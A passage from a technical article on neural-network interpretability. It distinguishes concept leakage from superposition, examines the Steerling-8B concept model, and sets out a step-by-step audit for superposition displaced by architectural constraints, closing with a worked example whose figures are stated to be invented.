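The predictor also seemed to use the concepts much as a pure bottleneck does. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two models shared 4.3 of these units on average. Two pure bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and the overlap was only 2.0 when the side channel lacked the extra loss.

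That is good evidence that the important concepts stay important, but weak evidence that the side channel is minor. Five hundred small weights can together easily outweigh five large ones, and the gain of about 26 percentage points shows that the unlabelled units contribute a lot to accuracy. A user of this model gets only a partial explanation, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges. A pure bottleneck with the same 22 concepts can't fully explain the choice of species either, and it is wrong more often.

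### How leakage differs from superposition

Leakage is any extra information in a unit, however the unit carries it. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, with overlapping directions.

The value of the "has wings" unit is $0.01 + 0.89w + 0.09f$, where $w$ is 1 for animals with wings and $f$ is 1 for those that fly. The unit stores two features in one dimension, and thresholds can recover both because no animal in the example flies without wings.

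But the digit probabilities leaked without any sign that the encoder had stored parity as a feature. Their values varied with the position of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information in a side channel as leakage, even though the channel has its own dimensions and need not overlap with anything. And CTL and ICL cover only the concepts, so an encoder's earlier layers could contain extensive superposition without affecting either measure.

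A high leakage score therefore does not measure superposition. The comparison between what a unit's label implies and the information its value carries also applies to other architectures, and rounding is one way to make it. The comparison is harder for most language models because nobody knows the true value of each feature.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns from labelled concepts. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes three pathways to the output. One carries about 33,000 "known" concepts learned with supervision, another carries about 100,000 "discovered" concepts learned without labels, and a residual, which is separate from a transformer's residual stream, carries whatever remains. The concepts add linearly to the score of each possible token, so one can calculate exactly how much each contributes.

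On held-out text, known and discovered concepts together made up over 84% of the contribution to token scores, leaving less than 16% for the residual. Guide Labs does not say how the 84% divides between the two kinds, so the share from known concepts, the ones named in advance, could be much smaller.

The residual can also decide which token wins while supplying a small share of the score. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the scores of two candidate tokens and the residual adds 2 to one of them. The residual supplies 17% of the winning score, but it alone determines the winner. Guide Labs partly addresses this by testing the model without the residual, and removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This supports the claim that most of the useful signal passes through the concepts, at least for those tasks.

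None of this shows what information each concept unit carries. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, but accurate detection doesn't rule out leakage, since the models of 3D shapes had perfect concept accuracy and still differed greatly in leakage. The strength of a known concept in Steerling-8B could also carry information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Guide Labs has labels for these concepts, so it could test this by comparing how well the labels and the model's concept values predict the next token.

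## How to audit an architecture for displaced superposition

No complete audit for displaced superposition appears to have been published, but most of the necessary tests already exist. The audit below starts with checks that require no experiments, because they help decide which measurements are worth making.

### List every path to the output

The auditor lists every route information can take from the input to the output, and marks which components and ranges of values the constraint covers. In a transformer with top-k MLP layers, the unmarked items are the embeddings, the attention heads, the residual stream and the exact strengths of the active neurons. Displacement is possible if an unmarked path has room for more features, but that room doesn't show that it has happened.

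Component names can mislead, so it is safer to work from the equations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give them for Steerling-8B, the model built around labelled concepts. Just before the output, its concept module rewrites the hidden state $h$ as

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u,$$

where $\hat k$ comes from the known concepts, $\hat u$ from the discovered ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Madsen and colleagues call this a bottleneck, but substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar h = h$. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives everything that was in the hidden state. Only training limits what the residual carries, because random parts of it are missing at each step and the model learns not to rely on it.

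The discovered concepts also belong on the unmarked list. To save memory, the model builds their roughly 100,000 directions from a much smaller set of shared directions. The concept directions all lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state, so they must overlap heavily, and none of the four terms in the training loss penalizes that overlap.

### Find out what the constraint cost

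If ordinary networks mix features because it lowers the loss, a network that prevents the mixing should need more width or compute to reach the same loss. An auditor can check this by training ordinary networks of several sizes, picking the one whose loss matches the designed network's, and comparing the two networks' width and compute. The Sparse Transformer needed more width and weight-sparse transformers need more compute, but SoLU with its extra LayerNorm needed almost no more of either, which is a reason to suspect that features still mix in some unregularized part of the network.

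By the same reasoning, Steerling-8B is worth auditing. Madsen and colleagues report that its concept module imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale, and that larger models send more of the prediction through concepts and less through the residual. So if labelling the known concepts displaced any superposition, it is more likely to be in the discovered concepts than in the residual.

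A constraint can leave performance unchanged without displacing superposition. For example, steering the feature decoder did not hurt its performance because the network already had enough neurons. A large drop in performance does not rule out displacement either, since a network can discard some features and move others.

### Score units over their whole range

The next step is to write one description for each unit and test it separately on strong, medium and weak activations. Scores based on top activations can miss a second meaning. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found an image-classifier neuron whose strongest activations came from snow and weaker ones from dogs.

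Neurons that look monosemantic at their highest activations may often respond to unrelated concepts at lower ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 units over their full range and judged about 85% of them polysemantic, while earlier researchers who considered only the highest activations had found 31%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a neuron passed the full-range test only if its labels in every range were related, which gave it more chances to fail.

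How an auditor divides the activation range also matters, because with equal intervals, one extreme value can push nearly all the other examples into the lowest interval. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead sort each unit's activations into low, medium and high groups by rank. They show a language model one example from each group and ask it to order them using only the unit's description, so guessing succeeds one time in six. To check the method, they wrote incorrect descriptions for 80 synthetic features, swapping the high and medium activations. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while tests that check only whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

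Zhang and Wang also found that a plain average over units can be slightly too high. Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven types of autoencoder, but an audit should still report the most heavily used units separately. For neurons, a good measure of use is the activation multiplied by the length of the output vector, since that is the size of what the neuron adds to the stream.

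The auditor should then repeat the scoring on the values after each normalization step, re-sorting the examples because normalization can change their order. The auditor is looking for a score that drops more than it does in an ordinary network with the same loss, either from strong activations to weak ones or from before a normalization step to after it.

A falling score doesn't always mean that unrelated features share the unit. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* found that weak activations often correspond to general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and strong ones to more specific objects. Even when unrelated concepts do share a unit, a later layer may be able to partly separate them by activation strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's range, with some overlap.

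### Test whether the model uses what the score misses

Weak, off-topic activations matter only if the model uses them, which an auditor can test with three edits. The first sets every activation below, say, a tenth of the unit's maximum to zero. The second replaces each active value with the unit's average active value. The third replaces the scale that each normalization step computes for every token with a constant, such as its average over a large sample of text. Drori instead reused the scales from the full model, but that works only in a pruned circuit, because it would change nothing in the full model.

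If the same edit raises loss more in the designed network than in the ordinary one, that suggests the designed network carries more information in faint activations or exact magnitudes.

All three edits can also raise the loss for reasons other than superposition. For example, one circuit described by Gao and colleagues stores nesting depth in a single channel. Rounding would destroy that information, even though the channel has only one meaning. Later layers may also fail because the edits give them values they never received in training.

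An auditor can narrow the explanation by removing only the weak activations on text that doesn't fit the unit's description. If the loss still rises, the model is using content that the description leaves out. Briefly training the model further would let later layers adapt to the edit, but it would also let the model move the information elsewhere, so an audit should report the loss before and after this training.

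### Measure displacement

For each unregularized part $p$, displacement is

$$D_p = M_p(\text{designed}) - M_p(\text{ordinary}),$$

where $M_p$ is a measure of mixing and the two networks have the same prediction loss. It is best to report a separate value for every part. If mixing rises in the stream and falls in attention, a total could come out near zero.

The hard part is choosing $M$. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose one that doesn't require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on the part, calculate each learned feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and define the number of effective features as

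$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The measure of superposition is $F$, the effective number of features, divided by the number of dimensions. Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one of them has 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. In toy models that represented 20 features with five neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

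The absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into pieces. They therefore recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings, which $D_p$ requires anyway.

A more serious problem is that $F$ gives little weight to rare features. Suppose 100 common features share 90% of the activation equally and 10,000 rare ones share the other 10% equally. $F$ is then about 219, compared with 100 for the common features alone, so the 10,000 rare features only about double it. Rare features are the easiest to store in superposition, so they are the ones a network would most likely displace. An audit should report $F$ along with the number of features it finds at each frequency.

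An auditor also needs to measure both networks at the same point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis. Comparing one network's neurons with another's outputs could therefore show a large difference even if no superposition had been displaced.

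Finally, the audit must show that the constraint caused the difference. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) has a useful design for this. It splits the residual stream into two channels, only one of which the output layer reads, and compares networks with the same parameter count, data, optimizer and number of training tokens. One version has a sixfold stronger sparsity penalty on the output channel, to test whether the penalty prevents extreme activations there. An audit could similarly vary the strength of the constraint on the MLP neurons and measure mixing in the residual stream and attention. If the constraint causes displacement, strengthening it should generally increase the displacement.

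### Remove the unexplained remainder

Every analysis leaves something out, such as a residual channel, a group of mixed neurons or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. To find out how much the model depends on it, remove it and calculate

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{without remainder}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{without the whole part}} - L_{\text{full}}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss on ordinary text. If the full loss is 3.0, removing the remainder raises it to 3.4 and removing the whole part raises it to 5.0, then $R$ is 0.2. Arora and colleagues normalize their circuit tests in much the same way. They also run the reverse test, which here would mean removing the explained portion and keeping the remainder. An audit needs both, because if the two portions are redundant, removing either one alone may do little damage.

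The result of an audit can depend on which parts of the model are counted as the remainder. In Steerling-8B, one of the training losses pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out. The residual is therefore small partly by design, so removing it alone, as Guide Labs did, is a weak test of how much the known concepts explain. A stricter test would remove the discovered concepts and the residual together.

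A high $R$ doesn't prove that the interpretable part couldn't have done more. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes how a residual can quickly learn the whole task during training, after which the interpretable part stops improving. It proposes training the interpretable part on its own loss and letting the residual learn only what is left, with no gradient flowing from the residual back into the interpretable part. Switching off the residual then leaves the same model as training the interpretable part alone.

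Some remainders are dense, meaning they are active on nearly every token. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues propose handling this content separately. They trained a sparse autoencoder alongside a small linear channel that could pass on only 24 directions of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream. With the channel, the autoencoder learned up to 84% fewer dense features, and its other features matched known concepts better.

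Those 24 directions are about 1% of the stream, but removing what the channel had absorbed raised the model's loss 7.5-fold. Accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic fell from 98.7% to chance. An audit that explained only the other 99% of directions would therefore miss something essential to the model's performance.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance, which Deng and colleagues describe as geometrically almost identical, raised the loss only 2.8-fold. The result apparently depends heavily on small differences in what one removes. Part of the damage may also come from disrupting later normalization steps rather than losing information. Setting the remainder to its average instead of zero would help separate these effects.

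A dense remainder isn't necessarily displaced superposition. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some dense features in ordinary models have identifiable functions, such as tracking a token's position or its part of speech. When they removed the directions these features occupied and trained new sparse autoencoders, fewer dense features appeared, which suggests that the density came from the residual stream rather than from the training method. An architecture could give some of this content its own channel from the start. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that giving position its own read-only channels made their weight-sparse models more interpretable.

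### How well do dictionaries recover known neurons?

Most measurements of the stream and attention rely on learned dictionaries, so the dictionaries' accuracy limits the audit. Korznikov and colleagues tested two kinds, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, on the middle MLP layer of the Sparse Transformer, where the neurons are known. The autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output, and the transcoder predicts that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer.

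For each neuron's output vector $v_i$, they found the closest learned vector $r_j$ and averaged the similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j).$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. A perfect score is 1, and a dictionary of random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. A learned vector with a cosine of 0.709 to the true one has about half of its squared length along that direction, compared with about a fifth at 0.465.

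The transcoder outscored the autoencoder, even though the test conditions should have suited the autoencoder. The layer's output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, so a perfect dictionary existed, and the autoencoder received as input the same output it had to reconstruct. The transcoder had the harder task of learning how the layer computes that output, but it had the same form as the layer, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other sparsity levels and other ways of selecting active features. The transcoder scored higher every time, and the autoencoder never scored above 0.469.

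An autoencoder may reconstruct the output well from convenient directions the model doesn't use, while a transcoder has to reproduce the computation. A transcoder can imitate the layers that read from and write to the residual stream, but it can't be trained in the same way on the stream itself, which is a running sum rather than a computation with an input and an output. Auditors therefore mostly have to rely on autoencoders, the weaker tool, to check the residual stream, where displacement seems most likely.

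### Comparing autoencoders with random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) further tested the weaker tool, sparse autoencoders, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built synthetic activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

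They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some of the weights frozen at random values, or held close to them. The best of these baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on three common tests:

| Test | Best baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching features to written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

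The baseline that did best at editing was only partly random. Training could change its directions as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allowed a cosine of up to 0.6 with almost any feature that training favoured. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.56. So autoencoders do learn something from training, but a good score on these tests isn't enough to show that the features are real. An audit should include frozen baselines for both networks and disregard any difference that the baselines reproduce.

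Apparent superposition could also come from the input text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows in a toy model that if the inputs already contain sparse, overlapping features, multiplying them by a random matrix preserves the overlap. Comparing each network with an untrained copy would show how much of the apparent superposition comes from training.

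The sanity checks did not include transcoders, so it is unknown whether frozen transcoders would come as close to trained ones.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The value of a negative result depends on how often the search finds displaced features when they are present, which auditors rarely know. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a stream holds displaced features. If the search would find them 10% of the time when they are present, finding nothing lowers that probability only to about 47%. If it would find them 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%.

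The synthetic tests suggest that dictionaries are least likely to recover rare features, which are the ones a network would most likely displace. Comparing two networks does not remove this problem, because if the dictionaries miss the same rare features in both, the measured displacement is zero regardless of how much displacement occurred.

An auditor can estimate the search's success rate by planting features. The auditor adds known directions to recorded activations, each on a random subset of tokens, and trains the dictionary on the result. The share of planted features that the dictionary recovers, at each frequency and strength, is an estimate of the success rate for real features. It is probably optimistic, because real features are often correlated and may be harder to separate than planted ones.

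### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two teams each build a transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can fire at a time. An ordinary transformer with 1,024 neurons per layer has the same loss, so both teams need layers eight times as wide to match it. Attention and the residual stream are unconstrained. The auditor trains five copies of each network from different random seeds and averages the results.

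| Measurement | Ordinary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Neuron score, strong activations | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neuron score, weak activations | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rise in loss without weak activations | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effective features per stream dimension | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Extra features needed if each uses one head | 2.5× | 3.4× | 2.4× |
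| Rise in loss without the dictionary's error | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The neurons of A and B are equally readable, and neither model relies much on weak activations. Someone who examined only the MLP layers would rate the two designs the same.

In the stream, the displacement is $3.9 - 3.0 = 0.9$ features per dimension for A and 0.1 for B. If the copies of each network vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each difference is about 0.06, so A's displacement is far larger than chance variation would explain, while B's is not clearly different from zero. Similarly, restricting each feature to one attention head does more damage in A than in the ordinary network, but no more in B. A also depends more on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

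Before concluding that A has displaced features, the auditor plants known features in the streams. The dictionary recovers 40% of them in both A and the ordinary network, so better recovery can't explain the difference between the two. If it had recovered 40% in A but only 30% in the ordinary network, the difference could have been an artefact, since $3.0 \times 40/30 = 4.0$. The auditor also trains a version of A with 64 active neurons, adjusting its width to keep the loss the same, and the displacement falls to 0.3. Together these results are good evidence that the limit on active neurons pushed features into A's stream.

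B's stream still holds 3.1 effective features per dimension, which is a lot of superposition, but about as much as in an ordinary network's stream. The audit could have missed a difference of up to about 0.13 per dimension, or 33 effective features in the whole stream. If the dictionary recovered only 2% of planted features that occur less than once in 10,000 tokens, B could have displaced many such features without changing any number in the table.
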